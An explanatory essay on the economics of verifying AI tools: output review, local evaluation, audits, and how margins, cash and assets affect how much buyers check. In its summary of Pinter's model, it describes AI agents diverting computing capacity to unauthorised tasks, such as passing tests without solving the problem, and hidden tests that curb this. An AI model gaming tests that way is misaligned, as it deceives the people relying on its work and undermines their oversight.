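# Who pays for verification when AI customers operate on thin margins

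## What checking an AI tool involves and who can be charged for it

Organisations of every kind now buy AI tools that draft documents, sort records, write code and answer customers. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about 55% of US workers said that they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 everyday tasks. The tools make mistakes, and many of the mistakes look like good work. An organisation that relies on such a tool therefore needs verification, the work of finding out whether the tool and its outputs are good enough. Verification costs money, and a company that keeps two or three cents of every dollar of revenue may be tempted to skip it. Whether such companies verify too little, and who bears the cost if they do, depends on what verification involves and who could pay for it.

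A hypothetical small office prepares insurance claims for doctors' practices. It handles 50,000 claims a year at $20 each, which brings in $1 million. After wages, rent and software it keeps $30,000, so its operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) is 3%. The office adopts an AI tool that reads the doctor's notes and drafts the claim, including the codes that identify the patient's treatment for the insurer. The office is the buyer, and the company that sells it the tool is the vendor, whether or not that company built the underlying model. If the tool picks a wrong code, the insurer may refuse the claim or pay too much, or a patient may get a bill for a treatment that never took place.

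### The work and its costs

The most familiar kind of verification is output review, in which somebody checks each output before anyone uses it. The buyer's own staff usually do this, and the cost rises with the number of outputs. If a clerk who earns $30 an hour spends one minute on each drafted claim, review costs 50 cents a claim and $25,000 a year, which is most of the office's profit. The tool also saves labour, so the $25,000 comes out of that saving first. But review is a new kind of cost. In the formal model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), it arises only when a worker hands a task to the machine, and each error caught adds the cost of redoing the task.

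Buyers rarely hire outsiders to check AI tools. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a paper on voice-operated AI in offices, puts the number of checks at hundreds or thousands a day where organisations in health care, law and finance use such tools at scale. It uses transaction-cost economics, the study of when firms buy a service and when they do the work themselves, to explain why buyers prefer to check in-house. AI tools fail unpredictably, so a buyer would struggle to write a contract telling an outside checker what to look for.

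Surveys give a rough idea of how much time checking takes. Workday, a maker of personnel software, surveyed 3,200 employees and found that about 37% of the time AI saved went back into correcting, clarifying or rewriting its output, according to Quartz's *AI mistakes limit time savings, Workday finds*. For small and medium-sized businesses, Mousicos (2026), in *Survey*, reports that rework, including editing and fact-checking, takes about 26% of the time they spend using AI. The workers in Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* saved roughly 11 hours a week and spent more than six on checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. All of these figures are self-reported, and they combine checking with repair, so they probably overstate the time spent on verification alone.

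Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* found that workers use 66% of AI outputs as produced or with only minor revisions. This figure doesn't measure how much checking they do, because a worker may leave an output unchanged after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong, or without checking it at all.

*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) treats verification as a separate cost because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, have made it much cheaper to get work done but not equally cheap to defend the result. Where judging the work takes expertise or context, the customer cannot cheaply confirm that it is good enough, sometimes even after using it. The paper expects the problem to ease where it comes only from a lack of evaluation tools. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that AI work grows with computing power while oversight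 grows only with the supply of competent people. A second AI model can do some of the checking for very little money, but if it shares the first model's blind spots, it will miss the same errors and give the customer false confidence.

Local evaluation means testing the tool on the buyer's own data or cases. The billing office could draw a sample of old claims, ask its best coder to work each one afresh, and compare the results with the tool's. How many claims it needs depends on how precise an answer it wants, and hardly at all on how many claims it handles. Suppose the true error rate is about 4% and the office wants to know it to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. The standard formula gives

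1.96² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.02² ≈ 370 claims.

At six minutes each, that is 37 hours of work, or about $1,100 at the same wage. Spread over 50,000 claims a year, the test costs about two cents a claim. An office with 5,000 claims a year would pay 22 cents a claim for the same information.

Real evaluations cost more than this sketch suggests. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) lists money for a validation study, expertise to analyse local data and a large enough sample among the things a hospital needs. A single hospital may never see enough patients with a rare condition, however much it spends. The paper also gives a reason not to rely on a vendor's own test results. Epic, a medical-records software company, offered a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation scored it 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than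 chance and 1 is perfect, far below the advertised performance.

One good test result does not stay reliable for long. Bielick and colleagues cite a study that followed four machine-learning models across 1.83 million records for two and a half years. Performance declined gradually, most noticeably at one year, as the patients changed. Tools therefore need monitoring, which means continuing to measure their performance while they are in use. The buyer usually does this, sometimes with software from the vendor. The cost depends more on how long the tool stays in service and how often the vendor changes the model than on how heavily the tool is used.

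In an audit, someone outside the team that runs the tool examines the tool or how the office uses it. The auditor may be a specialist firm, a client or, in a large company, another department. Auditors charge mainly by the scope of the audit, so this cost is largely fixed too.

Safe configuration means setting permissions, data access, logging and filters so that a tool can do little harm when it makes a mistake or someone misuses it. The billing office might let the tool draft claims but not submit them, and give it access to only one practice's records at a time. Unless the vendor has already chosen sensible defaults, the buyer's technical staff or a contractor configures the tool at installation. They have to revisit the settings whenever the office connects the tool to something new. Configuration is more a precaution than a check, but its cost belongs in the same budget as verification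 because a tool that can do less harm needs less checking.

### Margin, size and cash

The fixed costs of checking an AI tool are hard on a small buyer, which has few outputs to spread them over. If a buyer earns little on each output, costs that rise with use are a problem however large the buyer is. Discussions of "firms that can't afford to check" tend to confuse these two problems with each other and with a third, having no cash.

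Good public figures are available for margins. NYU Stern's *Margins by Sector (US)* (2026), a table by the finance professor Aswath Damodaran, gives these pre-tax operating margins as of January 2026.

| Sector | Companies | Operating margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grocery and food retail | 15 | 2.3% |
| Food wholesale | 13 | 2.6% |
| Healthcare support services | 104 | 3.0% |
| Trucking | 26 | 6.9% |
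| Business and consumer services | 155 | 12.3% |
| Hospitals and healthcare facilities | 31 | 13.4% |
| System and application software | 309 | 33.0% |
| All sectors except financial companies | 4,822 | 13.1% |

Companies in the first three rows have thin margins, keeping less than a quarter of what the average non-financial company keeps from each dollar of sales. Software companies, which include many AI vendors, keep 33 cents. However, Damodaran (2025) explains in *Data Update 1 for 2025* that the data cover only publicly traded companies. They therefore exclude a billing office with a handful of clerks, and the listed companies in the hospital row may have little in common with a rural hospital.

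A company with a thin margin can still have enormous resources. Costco, the warehouse retailer, had operating income of $11.69 billion on revenue of $303.15 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Costco Q4 2026* (2026). Its margin of about 3.9% was not far above the billing office's, but its free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and investing in it, was $9.39 billion. It had $14.16 billion in cash at the end of the previous fiscal year, according to Winder's *Costco Wholesale Corp. 4th Q Fiscal 2025 Earnings Review & Commentary*. The drug distributor Cencora has an even thinner margin. Its *Revenue of $84.8 billion for the Third Quarter* reports operating income of $1.1 billion for the quarter, or 1.3% of revenue. Either company could easily pay for a local evaluation, but reviewing every output of a tool used in every sale would be much harder to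 afford.

At the other end, some tiny firms have high margins. *Sole Proprietorship Returns, Tax Year 2022* (Dungan and Snyder, 2025) gives US tax data on businesses with a single owner. Those in legal services took in about $128,000 each on average and kept 46% of it as profit. Restaurants and bars took in almost as much, about $112,000, but kept only 4%. So we can't infer much about a firm's margin from its size. The 46% overstates the lawyers' margin, though, because tax returns of this kind do not deduct the owner's own pay. Their average profit was about $59,000, and subtracting a normal salary would remove much of that, perhaps all of it.

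A company is short of cash when it cannot pay for something now, even if the spending would earn its money back later. This can happen to a growing firm with a high margin if its clients take three months to pay. A related but separate problem is being judgment-proof, which means having too few assets to pay for the harm one might cause. A judgment-proof company may have the cash for an audit but little to lose from skipping it, because nobody can collect more in damages than the company owns.

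Small size, a shortage of cash and thin margins are different obstacles to checking, and the differences affect both the evidence and the remedies. A survey showing that small firms test their AI tools less often than large ones is evidence about size, but not necessarily about margins. If size is the obstacle, several small buyers could share one test. A loan would help a buyer that is short of cash, but not one that loses money on every output it reviews.

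### Who can pay

The buyer pays first, in wages and fees, and may then pass some of the cost on to its customers. If the billing office raises its price from $20 to $20.50, the doctors' practices pay for output review, unless they leave for a competitor that skips the review and still charges $20.

A vendor can pay by testing the tool more thoroughly before selling it, or by giving buyers the means to test it themselves. Bielick and colleagues want vendors to supply ready-made tools for local validation instead of leaving the job to buyers. The vendor will try to recover the money through its prices. It can charge everyone a little more, or it can use versioning, which means selling several versions of one product at different prices so that customers sort themselves by willingness to pay. With versioning, the better controls may go only to buyers of the more expensive version.

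Insurers pay for harm after it happens, mostly with premiums already collected from policyholders. They may still have reason to pay for an inspection if it saves them more in claims than it costs. The public can also pay, by funding test facilities or regulators. Bielick and colleagues ask for public infrastructure to support local evaluation, and suggest that similar institutions pool their validation data when one site has too few cases. They also raise the possibility that a hospital without the resources to evaluate a tool safely should not use it.

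That leaves the people outside the deal who are harmed by the errors. A patient who gets a wrong bill pays nothing towards verification, but loses money and spends hours on the phone because nobody checked the bill, and was never asked to consent to this.

### When low spending is too low

Suppose that another $1,000 of review would catch 40 more wrong claims a year. Each wrong claim costs the office $15 in rework and costs practices, patients and insurers a further $35. The $15 is the private loss, the part of the harm that falls on the buyer, and the total loss is $50. An office that counts only its private loss will not spend $1,000 to save $600, even though the extra review would prevent $2,000 of harm. This is underinvestment, which means spending so little on verification that one more dollar would prevent more than a dollar of total loss.

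By that definition, showing that thin-margin firms underinvest requires knowing how many errors the next dollar of checking would prevent and what those errors cost everyone. A survey of budgets contains neither figure, and firms may spend different amounts for other reasons. The richer office may handle surgical claims, where a single error costs thousands. The frugal office may use the tool only for appointment reminders, or have a vendor that has already done much of the testing. The richer office may also be spending too much. If its last $1,000 of review catches five wrong claims at $50 each, it is wasting $750, and the frugal office is right to stop earlier. Even two firms with identical budgets can both be spending too little.

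The dollar test also considers one buyer at a time, and the result can change when all buyers act together. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Diversion raises the risk of a common loss that hits every firm. Each firm treats that risk as fixed and ignores its own contribution to it, so the gap between private and total loss recurs on a larger scale.

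In Pinter's model, more verification by all firms does not necessarily leave people better off, because wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and part of the diversion comes back. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can help. The model is stylised and concerns misaligned agents rather than miscoded claims. Still, the billing office might overlook a similar way to fund checking. The $25,000 for review need not come out of profit if the office gives the tool fewer claims to draft.

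## How a buyer decides how much to check

A check is worth buying if the errors it can be expected to catch would have cost the buyer more than the check does:

error rate × share of errors caught × private loss per error > cost of the check.

Suppose a company settles warranty claims for manufacturers at $10 a case. Its AI tool gets 2% of cases wrong. A clerk can check a case for $0.25 and catches 80% of the errors, and each error that gets through does $40 of damage in total. For simplicity, assume that fixing a caught error costs nothing. The check then prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.80 × $40 = $0.64 of damage per case, more than twice the $0.25 it costs.

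Whether the company buys the check depends on how much of the $40 it has to pay. If it bears a quarter and its customers bear the rest, it loses $10 per error, and the check saves it 0.02 × 0.80 × $10 = $0.16. The check costs $0.25, so the company skips it. It would buy the check only if it bore at least about $15.60 of the $40.

A fine could supply the missing incentive. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proves that the level of checking that is best for an employee is also best for society if the chance of an audit times the fine equals the damage to outsiders per defect. Outsiders lose $30 on each warranty error, so if audits find one error in ten, the fine has to be $300, and the offender has to be able to pay it.

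Factories used a rule of this kind long before AI. The quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming applied it to parts from suppliers. A factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of one inspection divided by the cost of letting a defective part through, and otherwise inspect none. For the warranty company, allowing for the 20% of errors that the clerk misses, the threshold is an error rate of 0.8% if it bears the whole loss and 3.1% if it bears a quarter. The tool's error rate is 2%, so by this rule the company should check everything in the first case and nothing in the second.

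Deming's version requires conditions that AI tools seldom meet. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, the factory must test the final product before shipping it, and a defective part must always make the product fail that test. A wrongly settled claim usually goes straight to the customer, so the company may never learn what the error cost.

A buyer with several checks to choose from has to compare each one with the next cheaper one. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), which models chains of AI agents that pass work to one another, says to move to a stronger check only while the extra detection is worth the extra cost. Suppose a supervisor's second look would raise the warranty company's catch rate to 95% and the cost to $0.45. The company should stop at the clerk, because adding the supervisor prevents another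 $0.12 of damage for another $0.20. Comparing the second look with no checking at all would hide this, since together the two checks prevent $0.76 of damage for $0.45.

### Where the margin comes in

The company's margin is not part of the rule, because the company receives the $10 whether or not the clerk checks the case. Two companies with the same tool, the same check and the same private loss should therefore make the same choice, however much they earn.

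The table compares a company that has $0.30 left on each case, before it pays for errors or checks, with one that has $3.00.

| Margin before errors and checks | Share of loss borne | Profit without the check | Profit with the check | Best choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| $0.30 | A quarter | $0.10 | $0.01 | Use the tool unchecked |
| $3.00 | A quarter | $2.80 | $2.71 | Use the tool unchecked |
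| $0.30 | All | −$0.50 | −$0.11 | Stop using the tool |
| $3.00 | All | $2.20 | $2.59 | Use the tool and check |

When each company bears the whole loss, unchecked errors cost it $0.80 a case. Checking lowers that to $0.41, which is $0.25 for the clerk and $0.16 for the errors the clerk misses. The company with a margin of $3.00 a case therefore checks and keeps using the tool. The company with a margin of $0.30 loses money even with the check, though less than without it. It does better to stop using the tool for these cases unless it can raise its price by more than 11 cents. Whether checking is worthwhile thus depends on the loss and the cost of the check, but a company also needs enough margin to afford the tool.

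In the first two rows, each company bears a quarter of the loss and skips the check to save nine cents a case. Those nine cents are nine tenths of the thin-margin company's profit, so it could truthfully say that it can't afford to check. An observer could easily conclude that the thin margin is why it doesn't check, but the richer company skips the check too. Customers and other outsiders lose 60 cents on every case that either company handles, and the thin-margin company makes money on the tool only because it doesn't have to pay that 60 cents.

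This argument assumes that a company maximises its expected profit, pays for checks case by case, and can afford both the checks and its share of any harm. It may not hold if checking has fixed costs, or if the company is short of cash or has limited assets.

### How long to look

A clerk can glance at a case or spend ten minutes on it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

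1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find one. With κ at five minutes, the first five minutes find 63% of errors and the next five only another 23%. A worker who wants to minimise total time, including the time that missed errors cost later, keeps looking until the share of drafts that go out with an error falls to

κ / (c − R),

where c is the cost of a missed error in minutes and R is the time needed to repair one that the worker finds.

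In Lijo's example, a missed error wastes ten hours and a repair takes ten minutes, so the worker should stop checking a draft once the chance that it still contains an error falls to 0.85%. That takes about 12 minutes per draft if the tool gets 10% of drafts wrong, and four minutes if it gets 2% wrong. Either way, 0.85% of the drafts go out with an error. A better tool therefore reduces checking time but not the share of errors that get through, until its error rate drops below 0.85% and checking is no longer worth the time. The share stays constant only because of the search formula, and Lijo found that it varies under other detection curves.

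A buyer also checks less when it bears only part of the loss. If it bears a quarter of the ten hours, the stopping point rises to 3.6%. With a tool that gets 10% of drafts wrong, the buyer's staff then spend about five minutes on each draft instead of 12, and more than four times as many errors get through. The buyer still checks its outputs, so a survey that asked only whether it checks would miss the underinvestment.

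The buyer also has to know the error rate. To show with 95% confidence that it is no higher than 0.85%, someone has to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. If the buyer guesses instead, overestimating the tool's accuracy is riskier than underestimating it. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes the tool is ten times more accurate than it is can save about 12 minutes of measured time per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Believing it is ten times less accurate wastes only about seven minutes.

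Lijo tested part of this theory on AI reviewers. A Claude model checked short financial briefs, each containing nine figures, by looking up lines in company accounts. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When Lijo gave the error rate as 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three briefs out of four. At 10% and above, it checked every line. It almost never checked only some of the lines, although a single lookup caught about a third of the errors Lijo had planted.

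Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of briefs contained an error, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40. No wrong figures got through when it was told the true rate. An AI model with the costs written into its instructions is a poor guide to how clerks behave, but some buyers now use AI reviewers this way, and a vendor's optimistic accuracy figure could mislead those reviewers just as badly.

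How much output a buyer needs to check depends partly on the tool. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four AI models on six document tasks of the kind that regulated financial firms do every day, and scored 5,093 pieces of output. When a tool gave only answers, a reviewer could not tell which were doubtful and had to read them all. When it also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, a reviewer who started with the least confident answers needed to read only 49% of the output. In 17 of 20 set-ups, this kept the remaining errors within a limit of 1%. Having the tool check its own work as well cut the share to 44%, but took nearly twice as long to run and stayed within the limit in only 16 set-ups. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are tidier than real ones, so reviewers may need to read more in practice.

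If the warranty company could halve its review in this way and still catch 80% of the errors, the check would cost about 12 cents a case. The check would then be worth buying even for a company that bears only a quarter of the loss.

Buyers can also pay for a more accurate model instead of more checking. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) compares a cheap model that invents 20% of its answers with a more expensive one that invents 13%. In its numerical example, the cheap model with extra checking is the better choice if fewer than about 26% of users have a lot to lose from a wrong answer. Above that share, the more accurate model is worth its higher fee. A company that already reviews its outputs well has less reason to pay for a better model. For the warranty company, a model that halved the error rate to 1% would prevent 40 cents of damage per case if nobody checked, but only eight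 cents if the clerk already did.

### The worker and the institution

A company may decide that checking is worthwhile and still get little of it, because its employees choose how much to check. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi model that choice. For each task, the employee sets the probability of delegating it to the AI tool and the effort, s, put into checking the output, both between 0 and 1. An employee who finds an error redoes the task by hand.

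The detection function, φ(s), is the chance of finding an error if there is one. It is zero without effort, rises quickly at first and then flattens out. It is higher for workers who are better at checking. Once the worker has delegated a task, the net benefit of checking it is the verification surplus:

Φ(s) = (1 − a) × [(b + l) × w − m] × φ(s) − v(s).

Here a is the chance that the AI tool gets the task right, w is the chance that the worker does, b is what the worker gains from success, l is what the worker loses from failure, m is the cost of doing the task by hand, and v(s) is the cost of checking. This is a more detailed version of the rule for the $0.25 check. It multiplies the error rate by the value of correcting an error and the share of errors caught, then subtracts the cost of checking. A correction is worth less than in the earlier rule because redoing the task takes work and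 may fail.

The worker delegates if using the tool with the best amount of checking is better than doing the task by hand. In the model, the worker's payoff is linear in the probability of delegating, so unless the two options are exactly equal, it is best to delegate every task or none. A tiny difference in ability can therefore switch the worker from one to the other.

In the paper's illustrative example, a small increase in checking ability can abruptly change how a worker uses the AI tool. The tool succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and checking ability runs from 0 to 1. For a fast worker, doing the task by hand takes one unit of effort. This worker does everything by hand at a checking ability of 0.35, but at 0.36 delegates everything and checks with about three quarters of the maximum effort.

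The worker gains slightly from the switch, because delegating and checking takes less effort than doing the task. The institution loses, because even with that checking the worker misses almost two thirds of the tool's errors, and the success rate falls from 75% to about 74.3%. The institution has more at stake in each task than the worker does, and in this example it counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a loss to itself, so the saved effort is worth little to it. The institution judges workers by results and doesn't control how they reach them.

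A similar jump can separate checked from unchecked use, but only if the first bit of checking finds almost nothing or a check is expensive to start. In the basic model, the first bit of effort finds the easiest errors, so a worker who is just good enough to benefit from checking starts with a little and does more as ability rises. But a clerk may have to open the customer's file and read the whole history before any mistake becomes visible. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi try a detection function of this kind, in which the first bit of effort finds almost nothing. For a slower worker, whose cost of doing the task by hand is 2.5 units, the best effort then jumps from zero to the maximum as checking ability passes about 0.44. Two clerks of nearly equal skill could therefore use the same tool, one checking its work fully and the other not at all, without either being careless.

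In this model, several ordinary changes at work can push people towards using the tool's output unchecked. Under a tight time limit, workers who check too poorly to gain from checking may also lack the time to do the task by hand, so they use the output as it is. Overestimating the tool's accuracy can also lead workers to skip checking. A better tool can even lower the quality of the work if a fast worker who checks badly stops doing the task by hand because of it. The institution can pay for checking directly where it can observe the checking, and in the model this increases the range of workers who check.

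Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi apply the model to one clinician from a set of chest X-ray readings. Across 38 cases, the clinician agreed with the experts on all 14 conditions 44.7% of the time when working alone and 39.5% of the time with the AI tool, compared with 36.8% for the tool alone. They estimate that the clinician caught only about 9% of the tool's errors and would have done better working alone. Results from one clinician can illustrate the theory but can't test it. They also left out the few cases in which the clinician overruled a correct answer from the tool, because the model assumes that checking never introduces errors.

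Even after the law makes the warranty company bear the whole $40, a clerk who earns the same wage whether or not an error gets through may lose almost nothing from each error.

### When every firm verifies more

So far, each buyer has taken wages and other firms' behaviour as given. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* considers many firms together and concludes that they verify too little whenever they bear only part of the loss. It adds that one firm's verification produces precedents, tools and safety knowledge that other firms use without paying. Pinter lets wages adjust and reaches a less definite answer.

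Verification means something narrower in Pinter's model than in the warranty example. It refers to the controls that owners pay to put on their own AI agents, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for software that only appears to work. These controls weaken the agents' incentive to divert computing capacity from useful work.

If a single firm verifies more, its agent does more useful work, and the firm hires people to work alongside it at the going wage. If all firms verify more, they compete for a fixed supply of workers and bid up wages. Higher wages reduce the profit on useful AI work, which brings back part of the diversion. Each owner therefore expected too much from verification, because they calculated the return at the old wage. The renewed diversion is a loss to society, but the higher wage itself is not, since workers gain what owners pay.

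If diversion posed no risk to other firms, owners would therefore buy slightly too much verification, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off. In the full model, however, verification also lowers the risk of a common loss. Owners ignore the protection this gives other firms, which pushes them toward buying too little. Either effect can be larger, so owners do not necessarily buy too little overall.

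Pinter gets a clearer result when firms move money from AI capacity to verification. Suppose every firm bought a little less capacity and spent the savings on controls. If the common risk stayed the same, the better-controlled agents would do as much useful work as before. Firms would want the same number of workers, so wages would not rise and undo the gain. But the agents would divert less capacity, so the common risk would fall. That would make useful work more attractive to the agents and reduce people's expected losses. In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert about 37% of capacity before the shift, and a small shift raises welfare.

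The result holds for small changes from the amounts of capacity and verification that owners have chosen for their own profit. It also requires that agents are diverting some capacity, that diversion adds to the common risk, and that the feedback through that risk is weak enough that one extra unit of diversion leads to less than one further unit. Pinter chose the numbers in the example for illustration and did not estimate them from data. All firms in the basic model are identical, so it cannot show whether firms with thin margins would verify less than the rest.

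## Why thin margins might lower spending on checks, and why they might not

The rule for buying a check can leave out a company's margin as long as the company has enough cash and assets and pays for checks case by case. If any of these conditions fails, a company with thin margins may check less than it should under the rule. It may also check too little if its customers can't tell checked work from unchecked work and so won't pay extra for checked work. These problems can affect companies with high margins too.

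### A lack of cash

Suppose a $12,000 test would show the billing office which kinds of claims its AI tool gets wrong, and would save it $1,500 a month in rework for the next year. The office would save $18,000 in total, so it should buy the test, even if it has to borrow the money. After a year's interest at 10%, it would still be $4,800 ahead. But a bank may not want to lend against a test report, which it couldn't sell if the office went bankrupt. Without a loan, an office with $8,000 in its account and wages due on Friday will put the test off.

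A thin margin makes this more likely because it slows saving. With a profit of $30,000 a year, the office needs almost five months to save $12,000. At a 13% margin on the same revenue, it would need just over one month. But a thin margin doesn't always leave a company short of cash. Costco, for example, has billions.

Testing the tool also uses cash that the office could spend on something else. Suppose the office does have the $12,000, but could use it to train a clerk for a new contract that would bring in $25,000. It would do both if it could borrow, but otherwise it takes the contract and leaves the tool untested. *Collateral, Risk Management, and the Distribution of Debt Capacity* (Rampini and Viswanathan, 2010) makes a similar argument about hedging, which means buying financial protection against events such as a rise in prices. Hedging and borrowing both use up collateral, so a firm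 that hedges has less left to finance its investments. Productive firms with little capital give up the most by hedging, so they hedge least.

Earlier theory predicted instead that firms short of finance would protect themselves more, because they could least afford a loss. Testing uses cash rather than collateral, but the trade-off is much the same. A fast-growing company with high margins could therefore test its AI tools less than a stagnant company with thin margins.

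If a lack of cash limits spending on checks, that spending should rise when money arrives. In *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988) start from the fact that a firm's investment would not depend on its finances if capital markets were perfect. They found that investment followed cash flow more closely in the firms that, according to their model, were most likely to have trouble raising outside money. For AI checks, a tax refund would test the idea better than a good month of sales, because a refund adds cash and changes little else, while higher sales also bring more cases to check.

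A lack of cash should mainly delay tests and audits, which pay off over months or years. Output review may pay for itself within weeks if insurers quickly reject wrong claims.

### Few assets

A company can have enough cash for a check and still gain little from it. Suppose a $5,000 check cuts the yearly chance of a $2 million harm from 1% to 0.5%. On average, it prevents 0.005 × $2 million = $10,000 of harm, twice its cost. But a company with $200,000 in assets can't lose more than $200,000, so the check saves it only 0.005 × $200,000 = $1,000. It will skip the check, as will any company with less than $1 million in assets.

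*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the classic analysis of companies that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. A company with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. In Shavell's model, companies with very few assets take no care, and above a certain level of assets, care rises with assets. Companies with few assets also have less reason to buy liability insurance. If the company with $30,000 insured itself against the full $100,000, seven tenths of the premium would cover losses that it would otherwise leave to the victim. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines the two possible remedies named in its title, both of which may also keep some companies with few assets out of the business.

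The problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a company liable only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose courts regard the $5,000 check as sufficient care. A company that buys the check then owes nothing even if harm occurs, while a company that skips it runs a 1% risk of losing all its assets. The check therefore breaks even at $500,000 of assets instead of $1 million. The company with $200,000 still skips it, because its expected loss without the check is only $2,000.

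A company with few assets may also use a tool it shouldn't use at all. If the tool saves the company $8,000 a year, the company gains $6,000 after its expected loss of $2,000. But the unchecked tool causes an average of $20,000 of harm a year, and even with the check, the harm and the cost of checking come to $15,000. Shavell's example is a power company with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

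In Shavell's model, care takes effort but doesn't reduce the company's assets. Checking an AI tool does reduce them, and money spent on checks can't go to victims later. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that when care uses up assets, a company facing possible bankruptcy may take too much care as well as too little. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain why it may take too much. If an accident with probability p would take everything the company has, a dollar spent on care costs the company only 1 − p dollars on average, because it would have lost that dollar anyway if the accident happened.

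For example, suppose a company owns $100,000 and has a 50% chance of causing $100,000 of harm. A $22,000 check would lower the chance to 30%, which prevents $20,000 of harm on average, less than the check costs. But the company still buys it, because doing so lowers its expected loss from $50,000 to $45,400: it pays $22,000 and then has a 30% chance of losing its remaining $78,000. The saving comes partly at the expense of victims, who can now recover only $78,000. This effect hardly matters for rare disasters. With a 1% chance of harm, it lowers the company's effective cost by only one cent for each dollar spent on checking.

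*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) shows that overspending occurs only with precautions that make an accident less likely. A company that any accident would bankrupt has no reason to make the accident smaller. In one version of the model, a company spends too much on avoiding the accident and nothing on limiting the harm. Suppose the company with $200,000 could restrict its tool's access to customer records, so that the worst case fell from $2 million to $500,000. The restriction would prevent an average of $15,000 of harm a year, but it would be worth nothing to the company, because an accident would bankrupt it either way. Companies with few assets should therefore be especially likely to neglect safe configuration, at least where it limits the damage without making errors less likely.

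A company with high margins can still have little to lose, since its owners may take the profits out every year. They can also finance it with secured loans, which lenders collect before accident victims get anything. *Strategic judgment proofing* (2006) finds that a business owner who is short of cash will take on too much secured debt. Such a loan would solve a cash shortage, but it wouldn't give the owners more to lose. If companies spend too little on checks because they have few assets at risk, spending should rise when the owners put in more of their own money, but not when the company takes out a secured loan. These companies should mostly skip checks against rare disasters, because almost any company can pay for a $40 error.

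### Fixed costs

A $60,000 local evaluation costs $6 a case for a buyer with 10,000 cases and six cents a case for a buyer with a million. If it saves the buyer 50 cents a case, it pays for itself at 120,000 cases, whatever the buyer's margin. At 10,000 cases, a company that earns $50 a case and one that earns 60 cents would both spend $60,000 to save $5,000, so neither should buy the evaluation.

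A smaller buyer that refuses the evaluation isn't necessarily underinvesting. Even if the errors also cost outsiders $1.50 a case, the evaluation would prevent only $20,000 of total loss, a third of its price. But if 20 such buyers used the same tool on similar cases, they could share the evaluation for $3,000 each, or 30 cents a case, and it would prevent $400,000 of total loss. Nobody would run it if each buyer considered only what it could afford alone. Sharing removes the disadvantage of being small only to the extent that an evaluation on one buyer's cases applies to another's.

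One way to look for this effect is to compare how a single company treats its tools, since its margin, cash and assets are the same for all of them. If the effect exists, we would expect the company to test the tool that handles every order and skip testing the one that a few employees use once a week. Output review, which the company pays for case by case, should show this pattern much less.

### Quality that customers can't see

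Customers who can't judge quality will pay only for the average. Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* how this can destroy a market, using the example of used cars. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Every car should change hands. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2, so it is worth only three quarters of p to a buyer. Buyers would overpay at any price, so nobody trades.

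Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, applies the argument to work made with AI. A customer will inspect a piece of work only if

g × Δq ≥ c,

where g is how reliably inspection tells careful work from cheap AI output, on a scale from 0 to 1, Δq is the difference in their value, and c is the cost of inspection. Suppose careful bookkeeping is worth $100 to a customer and unchecked AI bookkeeping $60. An inspection costs $30 and has a reliability of 0.5. It is worth only $20 to the customer, who therefore doesn't inspect and pays every bookkeeper the same average price. If careful work costs $85 to produce, careful bookkeepers can survive only while they do at least 62.5% of the work. Once their share falls below that, the price no longer covers their costs. As they leave, it sinks towards $60, and the remaining careful bookkeepers have even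 less reason to stay.

Cao's careful producers are people who have spent years learning their field, but the same reasoning applies to a company that pays for output review when its competitors don't. Cao expects inspection to survive where mistakes are very costly, as in medicine, or where someone punishes them, as courts do when lawyers cite invented cases. It already fails in some other places. An examination Cao cites found that at least 50 of 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference had fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. This is evidence that inspection can fail, but not that careful authors leave as a result.

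Hidden AI use doesn't always make people less careful or hard-working. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) models employers who can't tell AI output from a worker's own. In this model, some workers who buy AI output still work harder than they would if employers could see their ability.

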